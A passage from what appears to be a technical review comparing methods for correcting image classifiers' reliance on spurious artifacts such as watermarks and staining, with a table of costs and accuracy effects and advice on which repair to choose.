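| DFR | Artifact labels for a balanced set | A few passes through a small set | 97.6% to 89.7% on UrbanCars |
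| Group DRO | Artifact labels for every picture | Often several hundred passes | 97.6% to 91.6% on UrbanCars |
| P-ClArC | Artifact labels for a sample | One or two minutes | Down 16 to 34 points on skin images |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact labels for a sample | Up to 200 passes or more, each 10% to 100% slower | Down 2 to 8 points on skin images |
| CFKD | A teacher's verdict on each altered picture | Highest, as it needs a generative model | Not reported separately |

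Some of the loss on UrbanCars results from the repair succeeding, because the ordinary test pictures there contain both shortcuts. ImageNet's validation images of cartons have no watermark, so the loss there is a better measure of real damage.

### Choosing a repair

When the artifact is known and easy to paste, the evidence favours adding it to training pictures of every class. This takes few resources, needs no artifact labels and hardly affects accuracy on clean pictures. If there are several such marks, it is better to add all of them. In a test with eight marks, correcting the model's reliance on only four lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

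Some known but diffuse artifacts, such as a tint or a compression setting, can still be imitated and applied to every class. If the effect can't be imitated, as may happen with a hospital's staining, but each group has hundreds of labelled pictures, DFR on a pretrained network is the sensible first choice, preferably with pictures held back from the original training. No method is dependable with only a handful of pictures per group. RR-ClArC did best on the symmetric tissue slides but failed on the asymmetric ones, while P-ClArC gave smaller but steadier gains.

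The evidence is weakest for unknown artifacts. CFKD has the best results, but only where a teacher can reliably judge the altered pictures. Letting a generative model propose and make the edits is not yet a good substitute, because in Alavi's tests only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the background to the other type. Identifying the artifact is usually a better use of effort, because it makes exact edits possible.
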